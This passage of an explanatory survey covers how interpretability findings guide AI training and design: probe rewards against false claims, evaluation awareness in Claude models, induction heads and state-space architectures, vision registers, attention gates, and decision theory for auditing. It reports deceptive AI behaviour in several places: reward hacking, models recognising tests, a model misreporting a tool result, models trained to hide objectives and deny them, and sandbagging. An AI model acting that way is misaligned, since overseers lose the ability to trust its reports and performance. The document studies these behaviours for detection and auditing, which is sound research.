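The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Ten percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, 35 from the rest of an answer being more accurate after a correction, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The original model, with the same monitoring and corrections but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of about 31%, so roughly half of the improvement didn't depend on training against the probes. The number of claims per answer hardly changed after training, so the model hadn't just become vaguer. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini as the judge.

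During training, the probes that produced the reward read a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own internal activity. Prasad and colleagues never used the false-claim probes as a reward. After training, those probes still worked on the new model: 85% of the claims they flagged were false, although they missed 44% of the false claims. In a check with one random seed, the reward probes gave nearly the same results on the trained model as on the frozen copy.

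Goodfire's post *Features as Rewards* presents this as a step from guesswork to "closed-loop control" of training. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath discuss the danger of reward hacking and how to shape what a model learns without working against the training process. The critical forum post's author concedes that Goodfire's wider programme, which splits each training update into meaningful parts and applies only some of them, differs from penalising bad thoughts, but doesn't know whether the difference is enough.

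The results with Gemma show that one round of such training can leave the probes working, but not that they would survive much longer training. Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the results, so its labels and judgements could share errors. There is also evidence of damage from Goodfire's study of preference data, in which one form of steering left models less responsive to the refusal direction.

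Goodfire's safeguards would also be less useful against evaluation awareness, because nobody has an independent record of whether a model recognised a test, whereas a grader can look up whether a claim is false. A frozen copy would not solve this, since its activity on the prompt stays the same whatever the trained model does. Training could change only the text of the answer, so the model would again learn not to mention tests. Anthropic's limit therefore makes sense for this problem even if Goodfire is right about false claims.

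### Diagnoses and repairs in Opus 4.6

Anthropic can use internal signals to find faulty training environments without adding them to the reward. While training Opus 4.6, Anthropic monitored features related to evaluation awareness. One class was active for good reason in about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts, which was few enough to sort into categories.

One category of cases came from an environment meant to teach the model not to be drawn into escalating flattery. It began with many turns of an increasingly emotional conversation the developers had written in advance. Other cases involved impossible tasks, such as querying a database that nobody had set up or proving a false theorem. Here the explanation identifies something a developer can change directly. A broken database is worth repairing anyway, but a more natural emotional conversation would be harder to produce.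 Anthropic does not say in that passage whether it changed these environments.

In another case, an explanation changed the diagnosis. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a tool that returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was lying.

They then computed an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another on the way to an output. The tool's result pushed the model towards an answer ending in 92. But the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that answer had more influence. The deception features became active after the model had written the wrong report. Anthropic concluded that the model did not plan to deceive, but afterwards internally represented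 its report as misleading.

The two diagnoses suggest different repairs. A developer who suspected deliberate lying might add general honesty training. If the problem is an earlier calculation that overrides the tool's result, a more specific repair would be to train the model on examples with surprising tool results and reward it for reporting them accurately. Anthropic tested neither repair in this case study, and the graph covers a single episode.

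The same system card also explains a fault without offering a fix. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One person wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before the message mentioned vodka, and the activation oracle described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. In five such conversations, each involving a different language, the model represented the language it would switch to long before it started writing in it.

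This explains when the model guesses a person's native language, but not which part of training taught it to answer in that language. The researchers also examined only conversations in which the model switched languages. It may often make the same guess and still answer in English, and if so, suppressing the guess would be the wrong fix. A developer could instead train the model to answer in the language of the message, which doesn't require this analysis.

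The problem with the clearest fix was what Anthropic calls answer thrashing. In one transcript, the model repeatedly calculated that a triangle had an area of 24 and then wrote 48. Training had rewarded 48 because the label in the training data was wrong. An attribution graph traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. The fix is to correct the label. However, Anthropic had often seen this behaviour on problems with wrong labels, so the graph confirmed a diagnosis that developers could make from the training records.

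### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated its suppression experiments on Opus 4.6 with an improved control, replacing random features with directions from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Suppressing one of the four test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the audits, mostly by making the model more willing to go along with misuse and harmful instructions. Suppressing the others had much smaller effects, as did the controls. According to Anthropic, the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real situations than the tests indicate, or it may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, which it would also do in real situations.

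Apollo Research also examined early checkpoints of Opus 4.6. The checkpoints' outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. The UK institute had found few such mentions in its own tests, so the rate depends heavily on the scenario.

Anthropic has since reported regularly on its models' unspoken recognition of tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released in April to selected partners only, has separate sections on unspoken awareness of tests and of graders. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of that card, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts.

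The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model mentioned tests more often than Mythos Preview did. Results from Petri, an auditing tool, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident they were wrong. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that most of the evaluators come from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

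Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions testing significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest. Removing suspected data from the training of Opus 4.5 therefore did not stop evaluation awareness from growing in later models, although nobody knows how high it would be if Anthropic had kept the data.

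In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

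## Findings that led to changes of architecture

The fixes described so far kept the model's architecture, but sometimes a developer concludes from a finding that the next model needs a different one. This requires a new pretraining run, so it is the most expensive change a developer can make. It also relies more heavily on the explanation, because the finding comes from existing models and has to hold for one that nobody has trained yet. A developer who edits an existing model can examine that model first.

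### How transformers copy earlier patterns

Most language models are transformers, a design built around attention. At each token, an attention head computes a query and compares it with a key from every token so far. It turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses those weights to average the tokens' values.

Suppose a model reads "Mira Voss opened the letter. Mira" and each word is one token. Induction heads continue the pattern in two steps:

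1. In an earlier layer, a head at "Voss" attends to the token before it and records in the activity for "Voss" that it follows "Mira".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mira" looks for a token that follows "Mira", finds "Voss", and makes it more likely as the next token.

Induction heads can complete a name that appeared earlier in the prompt, even if it never appeared in the training data. Elhage and colleagues described these heads in 2021. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that they play a major role in in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new pattern from the prompt without any change to the weights.

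Later experiments support this for simple patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

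### Recall tests for models without attention

Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State-space models avoid this by summarising everything they have read in a state of fixed size:

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

Here x_t is the current token, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. Doubling the text only doubles the number of updates. But early versions used the same A, B and C for every token, so whether a layer kept "Voss" could not depend on whether it followed "Mira".

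State space models predicted text less well than transformers. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tests based on the work on induction heads. In the first, a special marker appears twice in a sequence, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. The second, associative recall, lists several pairs of letters and numbers and then repeats one of the letters, and the model must give the number paired with it. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the correct answer is 2.

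| Model | Recall after a marker | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | |
| S4D, an earlier state-space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3, the new design | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model hesitates between at each step, so lower is better. Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier models had trouble remembering particular tokens and comparing tokens across a text. They designed the H3 layer to do both:

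output = Q ⊙ SSM₂(SSM₁(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are computed from the tokens, as in attention, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. In the example, SSM₁ stores the previous token. When the model reads "2", the first multiplication passes the 2 to SSM₂ because the previous token was "a". SSM₂ stores the 2 for the rest of the sequence, and the multiplication by Q outputs it when "a" appears again. The two parts work much like the two attention heads.

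The finding about induction heads led to a specific design, H3, which passed both tests. With about 125 million weights, H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer on real text. A version that kept two attention layers did better than the transformer, reaching a perplexity of 19.6.

### Where the recall test misled

A year later, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models on the same data and found that designs such as H3 still performed worse than attention. They then separated out the tokens that a model could predict by recall. Each of these completes a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the same text but was rare in the training data, like the second "Voss". These recall tokens made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap.

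Among models with about 125 to 170 million parameters, H3 had a perplexity of 6.75 on the recall tokens, while the attention model had 2.16. On all other tokens, their perplexities were almost equal, at 12.60 and 12.45. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted the recall tokens better than a 1.4-billion-parameter model with another architecture, Hyena.

H3 had scored 99.8% on associative recall, so the small test had failed to predict this. Arora and colleagues found that it was too easy. It asked one question, always at the end, and used fewer than 50 different tokens. Real text requires many recalls at different places, from a vocabulary of thousands. They wrote a harder version:

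A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

Two-layer attention models solved this recall task at every length tested, up to 512 tokens, with a vector of 64 numbers per token. To exceed 90% accuracy, H3 and similar models needed at least as many numbers per token as the text had tokens. These models combine tokens at distances fixed during training, but the distance between a name and its repetition varies from text to text.

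The researchers then used this explanation to change a simple model with about 360 million weights and no attention. They added attention to three layers, but only at tokens that had already appeared in the text. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the transformer's 9.44. Adding attention at random tokens instead raised perplexity to 12.94, which is strong evidence that the model needed attention for recall in particular. With attention at every token in those three layers, perplexity fell to 8.59, and the model used 18% less computation than the transformer.

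Training one of these models on 10 billion tokens would cost about $40 at Olmo 3's prices, given that computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A developer can therefore check the result of a small test against ordinary text before paying for a full run, but they still have to assume that the result holds for larger models. Arora and colleagues found the same weakness in an existing model with 7 billion weights.

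### What Mamba owes to induction heads

Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads directly influenced Mamba, a state-space design published in the same month as *Zoology*. They mean its "selective" updates, which let each token determine how the state changes. In the simplest case, the update is:

g_t = σ(w · x_t + b)

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t

If g_t is 0, the layer ignores the token, and if it is 1, the token replaces the old state. The model can therefore skip a filler word and keep a name.

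Gu and Dao (2023) state in *Mamba* that they built on intuition from "important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads". The selective copying task adapts an older memory test in which the tokens to remember were always the same distance from the answer, so models could pass by counting positions. When the distances were random, the earlier state-space layer S4 scored 18.3%, and adding selective updates raised this to 97.0%. S4 placed in the H3 design without selective updates scored only 57.0%.

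Gu and Dao also credit the gates of recurrent neural networks for the form of the update, and H3 and ideas from a gated form of attention for the overall block. They mention a limited kind of selection from 2020, before anyone had described induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall back even further, to work from 1969. Induction heads gave researchers a reason to think that recall mattered for language and a way to test for it, but the solution had several origins. It isn't clear from Gu and Dao's paper whether they would have made the same choice without the finding.

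Mamba solved the induction task perfectly on sequences of over a million tokens after training on sequences of 256. No other method worked beyond twice the training length, although the researchers tested attention only up to 16,384 tokens. The task used just 16 different tokens, a weakness it shares with the tests that H3 had passed. On standard language tests, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights averaged 63.3%, compared with 61.7% for Pythia, a transformer with 6.9 billion.

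That comparison is now out of date, and some of the largest models combine both approaches. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and 93 layers, of which 69 use a fixed-size state and 24 use attention. Fu and colleagues had found the same kind of combination useful in a model over 20,000 times smaller.

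### Scratch space in the background of images

In a second case, researchers started from a visible fault in the attention maps of several vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, alongside a summary token for the whole image. An attention map shows which patches the summary token attends to, and the faulty maps had bright spots on empty background.

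*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab et al., 2023) examined spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, an image model that worked poorly with a method for finding objects without labels. In one version of the model, 2.37% of tokens had a norm (the overall size of a token's activity) above 150, while most were below 100. The high-norm tokens mostly belonged to image patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain sky.

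Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what information they contained. A classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photo 17.1% of the time from an ordinary patch token and 79.1% of the time from a high-norm token. But the high-norm tokens had lost information about their own patch. A classifier could determine the patch's position for only 22.8% of them, compared with 41.7% of ordinary tokens. The researchers concluded that the model used redundant patches as scratch space for information about the whole image.

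They therefore gave new models four extra tokens, called registers, which don't correspond to any part of the image. The model can write to them while it runs, and the developer discards them at the end. This adds less than 2% to the computation. The high-norm patches disappeared, and DINOv2's success at locating objects in one dataset rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. Its image classification accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%. Another model, OpenCLIP, got slightly worse at locating objects, falling from 38.8% to 37.1%.

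Researchers had already used extra tokens, or registers, to improve translation. The explanation gave developers of image models a reason to adopt them. But anyone who already had a model without registers had to retrain it from scratch to add them.

### Registers without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, removed this requirement by finding out how the high-norm tokens arise. In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active at these tokens. When the researchers moved the neurons' activity to other patches, the high norms moved with it, even when the chosen patches formed the shape of a heart.

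They then added one untrained token, filled with zeros, and moved the activity there. The table compares three versions of DINOv2.

| Registers | Images classified correctly | Segmentation score | Objects located |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 48.2 | 32.2% |
| Four, trained with the model | 86.7% | 49.1 | 56.2% |
| One, added afterwards | 86.3% | 49.1 | 53.8% |

The untrained register achieved most of the benefit. Switching the neurons off would have been the wrong fix, because it reduced OpenCLIP's classification accuracy by about 20%. The model depends on the information in these tokens, so the developer has to provide somewhere else to store it.

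Unlike with the pneumonia model, knowing more about how the model worked made possible a repair that took much less compute. Darcet and colleagues knew what the tokens were for, which was enough to redesign the next model. Jiang and colleagues knew which neurons produced the tokens, so they could repair existing models. However, they tested mainly two models, and their method hardly changed how well OpenCLIP located objects.

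### How far the explanation extends

Developers of other vision transformers need to know whether their models use patches in the same way. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on more models. They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model, but several claims did not hold for all the others. Darcet and colleagues had found high-norm tokens only in large versions of DINOv2, but the new analysis also found them in small models. Some bright spots in attention maps corresponded to tokens without unusual norms.

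The biggest differences were in hierarchical transformers, which process an image at several resolutions. In one of these, PVT, high-norm tokens encoded their own position perfectly and were worse than ordinary tokens for classifying the image. Darcet and colleagues had found the opposite in both respects. If these tokens store positions rather than a summary of the image, a developer has less reason to expect registers to replace them.

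Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, question the explanation. They measured how often the patch most similar to the summary token lies on the main object. It did for 68.4% of images in ResNet, an older kind of network, but for only 42.7% in a vision transformer. Adding registers removed the high norms, but the figure was still only 41.5%.

Shi and colleagues think the cause is that training labels only the image as a whole, so the model can spread information about the object across the background and still get the label right. Limiting attention to small windows supported this explanation, raising their measure from 50.1% to 59.8% in a small model, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. They instead changed how the model builds its summary, selecting patches with more stable activity, and report improvements on 12 benchmarks.

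The two explanations lead to different designs, and each design improves what its researchers measured. Registers remain useful even if they don't remove a deeper cause. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes four registers at every model size, partly because they work well with its way of encoding positions.

### Attention sinks and gates

In a language model, each head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. It usually goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. If a developer saves memory by discarding the earliest tokens of a long conversation, including the sink, the model's predictions become far less accurate.

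Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried a remedy much like a register. They trained two models with 160 million weights each, one with a dedicated sink token at the start of every example. To handle long streams of text well, that model needed to keep only this initial token, while the ordinary model needed several.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, instead made it possible for a head to contribute almost nothing. They multiply its output Y by a gate:

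Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

The gate multiplies an attention head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which are computed from the activity at the current token using trained weights. When these numbers are near 0, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends. The gate reduced the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. It also reduced perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 in a model with 15 billion weights, and it slowed models down by less than 2%.

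The work by Qiu and colleagues is a weaker example of an explanation leading to a design, because they set out to study gates, compared over 30 variants, and found that the best one also removed the attention sink. Trial and error is affordable at this scale. Each token uses only 2.5 billion of the model's weights, so a run on 400 billion tokens would cost around $12,000 at Olmo 3's prices. Thirty such runs would cost about $350,000, far less than one full pretraining run.

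The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes designs that give a model an explicit alternative to the sink, such as gates, from those that try to remove its cause, for example by changing how attention weights are calculated. The second approach depends more on having the right explanation. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in models like GPT-2 to three interacting components. But architectures that lack any one of these components still develop sinks, so removing one may not prevent the sink in a new model. A gate doesn't depend on which components produce the sink, which may be why it is easier to carry over to new designs.

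Small experiments can also make a good design look useless. Rizwan and colleagues added the gate to models with about a million weights and could not reproduce its effect on the sink. A developer who tested the gate only at that size might have rejected a change that works in models thousands of times larger. The recall test had the opposite flaw, since it made H3 look as good as attention.

In the same experiments, changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink, so the architecture alone does not explain it. The sink also varied independently of how well a model recalled facts from different parts of a text, so a developer who removes the sink cannot assume that the model will use a long text more evenly.

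Kimi K3 has this kind of gate in its attention layers and accepts up to a million tokens. Qiu and colleagues had measured the gate's benefits only up to 128,000 tokens, where the model with the gate scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the model without it scored 31.7. Kimi K3's developers reported benchmark scores at a million tokens but did not measure the sink. Rizwan and colleagues have published a plan for measuring it, with the thresholds for success fixed in advance.

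## Measuring whether an explanation improved a decision

Developers might have made several of the repairs described so far without an explanation. OpenAI no longer needed a reward for a personality it was retiring, and a wrong label in the training data is worth correcting whether or not anyone has traced its effects inside the model. To find out whether an explanation helped, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to make this comparison exact.

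### The auditor's problem

One of their examples is an auditor who has to decide whether a language model's training data included toxic comments. The problem has five parts:

- The states are the possibilities the auditor can't observe directly. Either the training data included toxic comments (s = 1) or it didn't (s = 0).
- The actions are to flag the model or pass it.
- The signal v is what the auditor sees before deciding, such as a prompt, the model's continuation of it, and an explanation.
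- The scoring rule u(a, s) assigns a number to each action in each state. Here it is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score is the auditor's accuracy.
- The joint distribution p(v, s) gives the probability of each combination of signal and state. It also determines the prior, which is the probability of each state before the auditor sees anything.

An ideal agent knows this distribution, works out how probable each state is given the signal, and takes the action with the highest expected score. Its average score is:

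R_V = E_v[max over a of E[u(a, s) | v]]

An agent without the signal has to take the same action every time. The best it can do is:

R_∅ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

The value of information is the difference, Δ = R_V − R_∅. No auditor who sees only this signal can average more than R_V.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have toxic training data. Passing every model is correct 70% of the time, so the baseline accuracy is 0.70. Suppose also that a feature for insults raises an alarm for 80% of the toxic models (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90% of the clean ones (its specificity). That gives 240 correct alarms and 70 false ones. A model that triggers the alarm has a 77% chance of being toxic (240/310), and one that doesn't has a 9% chance (60/690). The ideal agent flags the first kind and passes the second, which is correct for 240 + 630 = 870 models. Its accuracy is 0.87, so the signal adds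 0.17 to the baseline.

A weaker feature has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 75%. It raises 150 correct alarms and 175 false ones, so an alarm increases the probability of toxic data from 30% to 46%. The model is still more likely to be clean, so the ideal agent passes it. The signal has no value here because it never changes the decision. An auditor who flagged a model at every alarm would be correct for 675 models, compared with 700 if they ignored the signal.

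Whether an explanation improved a decision depends on the scoring rule. The last column below gives the reduction in the average penalty per model, with a penalty of 2 points for missing a toxic model and 1 point for flagging a clean one.

| Signal | Toxic after an alarm | Toxic without an alarm | Value, errors equal | Value, misses count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 77% | 9% | 0.17 | 0.41 |
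| 50% sensitivity, 75% specificity | 46% | 22% | 0 | 0.125 |

The weaker signal has value if the penalty for a miss is between about 1.2 and 3.5 times the penalty for a false alarm. Below that range, the ideal agent passes every model, and above it, the agent flags every model. Auditors may not know the right penalties, so Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value over all possible thresholds. In this example, the stronger signal is at least as good as the weaker one under every scoring rule, so an auditor can choose between them without deciding on the penalties.

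An explanation's value also depends on which actions are feasible. If the auditor has no power to delay a release, even a perfect signal has no value for that decision. A developer has more options than flagging or passing. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman suggests changing the state to match those options. The state could be whether a repair based on the explanation makes the model less toxic on new prompts, instead of whether the data was toxic. This is closer to the developer's problem, but learning the answer requires carrying out the repair.

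Guo and colleagues also describe debugging as a decision problem, with the repaired model as the action and its accuracy on test data as the score. Under this scoring rule, the pneumonia model would score better if it kept the dangerous asthma term. Developers can use the formalism to measure how much an explanation contributes to a goal, but they have to choose the right goal first.

### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

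Many explanations are calculated from information the decision-maker already has. If x is the input, ŷ is the model's prediction and z is an explanation computed from both, then:

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

The ideal agent has the same beliefs with or without z, so it takes the same action and gets the same score. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers such an explanation is assuming that the people receiving it don't already make full use of what they see.

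The highest achievable score depends only on the task, so a better explanation method can't raise it. Researchers can calculate this score before recruiting participants. If an ideal agent gains little from the full information, the task is a poor test of any explanation.

This result holds only if the agent has all the information used to produce the explanation. Features depend on a model's internal activity, which can differ between two models that produce the same sentence. An auditor who sees only the text could therefore learn something new from the features, even with unlimited time. An ideal auditor who also had the weights would learn nothing new, because they could compute the features themselves.

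Real developers have limited time and computing power. Suppose a toxic model writes an insult in one of every 200 answers and a clean model never does. An auditor who has 10,000 answers but time to read only 20 has about a 10% chance of seeing an insult if the model is toxic, so their accuracy is about 0.73. If a feature reliably sorts the insults to the top, the auditor finds one almost every time, and their accuracy rises by about 0.27 to nearly 1. The feature wouldn't help an ideal agent, who would read all 10,000 answers.

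Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited agent who can benefit from an explanation. One gets only a blurred version of the available information, and an explanation can make a pattern easier to find. The other has the right beliefs but sometimes chooses the wrong action, and an explanation can help them judge when to trust the model's prediction. An agent who knows nothing about how signals relate to states benefits only if the explanation directly gives the probability of each state. For instance, an auditor can't conclude anything from an active insult feature without some idea of how often it is active in clean models.

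### What people did with explanations

Early studies of debugging were discouraging. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) gave people attributions, which show how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Participants failed to identify defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) tested explanations on models trained to rely on misleading signals, such as a blurred background. The explanations were ineffective when users did not know which signal to look for. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on such a signal when it didn't.

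Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 results, which likewise found that explanations did not significantly improve the everyday decisions people make with AI. To find out why, they reanalysed two earlier experiments and compared three quantities: how much an ideal agent could gain from the available information, how much of that gain people had not already achieved, and how much the explanation improved their decisions.

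In the first experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured about a fifth of the value available to an ideal agent. Highlighting the words that most influenced a model increased their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews increased it by 8. But highlighting random words increased it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. People may therefore have gained less from the content of the explanations than from some other effect of seeing them, such as reading more carefully.

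In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive. None of the explanations clearly helped, and some slightly reduced accuracy. People judged the reviews well without help, and the explanations added almost no information beyond what their own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues recommend testing people without explanations first, so that researchers can choose explanations that supply the information people miss.

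Hullman points out that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another, which makes many user studies hard to interpret. Suppose researchers tell auditors that missing a toxic model is twice as bad as flagging a clean one. With the weaker signal, auditors should then flag every model that raises an alarm. Their accuracy will be 0.675, below the 0.70 they would get by passing every model, so researchers who measure accuracy will conclude that the explanation did harm.

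Asking participants for probabilities can also show where a decision went wrong. After a weak alarm, the chance of toxic data is 46%, so an auditor aiming for accuracy should not flag the model. An auditor who estimates 46% and flags it anyway has understood the signal but made the wrong decision, and needs different help from one who flags it because they misread the signal and estimated 80%.

Guo and colleagues tested the auditing example by training two small language models, one with toxic comments and one without. The language model Qwen3-14B then stood in for a human auditor and judged which kind of model had continued a given text. They gave it the text and the continuation, and in some conditions also descriptions of the one to five most important SAE features. To calculate the best possible score, they grouped similar texts. Otherwise nearly every text would be unique, and an ideal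 agent fitted to the data would appear to get every answer right.

Three features gave an ideal agent nearly all of the useful information. The simulated auditor's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but rose by 2 percentage points with three and by 4 points with five. The auditor therefore did not use most of the available value, and Guo and colleagues suggest that training could help auditors use it.

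The experiment has several flaws. Only the prompt with features described Qwen as a security analyst, so part of the small gain could come from that difference in wording. The researchers also asked Qwen whether the model was "toxic/harmful" but scored the answers by what was in the model's training data. Neither prompt included the prior or the scoring rule, which Hullman considers the minimum that participants need to know. A study of human auditors could correct these flaws and would show whether people use the features better than Qwen did.

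### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Researchers also test explanations by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered the objective, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. This is evidence that this access helps auditors, but the successful teams had several tools, so the result does not show how much the SAEs contributed.

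AuditBench (2026) makes such comparisons easier. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly promoting a country's interests, all trained not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model with a given tool and makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess is correct.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the best results so far on this benchmark. They made about 600 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, each with a known behaviour, and trained one small set of additional weights that makes every version describe what it has learned. An auditor can attach these weights to a new version of the same model and question it. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads internal activity.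 An auditor who had to choose one tool from this list would do better with one that uses the model's output than with one that reads its internal activity.

The auditor in the earlier example needs to know how often a tool would wrongly flag a model. The benchmark can't measure this because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour. It also doesn't penalise the nine other guesses, which a developer would have to investigate.

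Another test by Shenoy and colleagues does allow this calculation. The UK AI Security Institute had trained two models to sandbag (deliberately perform below their ability), and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, the two models described sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that did not sandbag. If 30% of models sandbag, one response describing sandbagging raises the probability that the model sandbags to 47%, and an ideal agent scored on accuracy would still pass it. If a second such response is independent of the first, it raises the probability to 65%, and the agent would flag the model. Responses from the same model probably aren't independent, so an auditor would need to compare many of them with responses from other models.

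An explanation can also identify behaviours without identifying their cause. In a copy of the model that exploits reward biases, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 such behaviours, compared with only 2 without it. But the adapter never revealed the objective that connects them. A developer with this result might train away the 16 behaviours one at a time and leave the objective in place.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Agents with these descriptions outperformed other agents on an auditing benchmark, sometimes without access to the training data. The training rewards descriptions only for how accurately the activity can be rebuilt from them, which does not guarantee that they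 are true, so the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods.

### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

A tool that finds planted behaviours may still miss those that arise in ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They gave small models, with about 1 billion weights, one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk. Most add the quirk after normal training, as researchers usually do. One instead changes part of the preference data in the original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour would normally arise.

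A quirk is easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions showed it at similar rates. They then used four tools that read the models' internal activity. For two of the tools, a language model that didn't know the quirk had to guess it from the tool's results on prompts unrelated to the quirk.

How easily the tools revealed a quirk varied greatly with the training method. Quirks built into the original training were often harder to find than those added later. They were harder still to find when a model had learned them by imitating the answers of another model that had the quirk. No other training method was consistently easy or hard across quirks, tools and models, so researchers can't apply a simple correction to earlier results. The researchers left SAEs out of the main comparison because SAEs gave too little useful signal.

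In decision-theoretic terms, the joint distribution in the test differs from the one that auditors face in practice. With the earlier prior of 30% and specificity of 90%, a signal with sensitivity q is worth:

Δ = max(0, 0.3q − 0.07)

At a sensitivity of 80%, the tool's value is 0.17. If it catches only half of naturally arising cases, its value falls to 0.08, and at sensitivities below about 23% its value is zero. An auditor who relied on the benchmark figure would overestimate the tool's value and might also put too much trust in a model that passed. The quirks in this study were harmless and the models small, so the loss in value could be smaller or larger for the models developers most want to audit.

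### Steering compared with simpler methods

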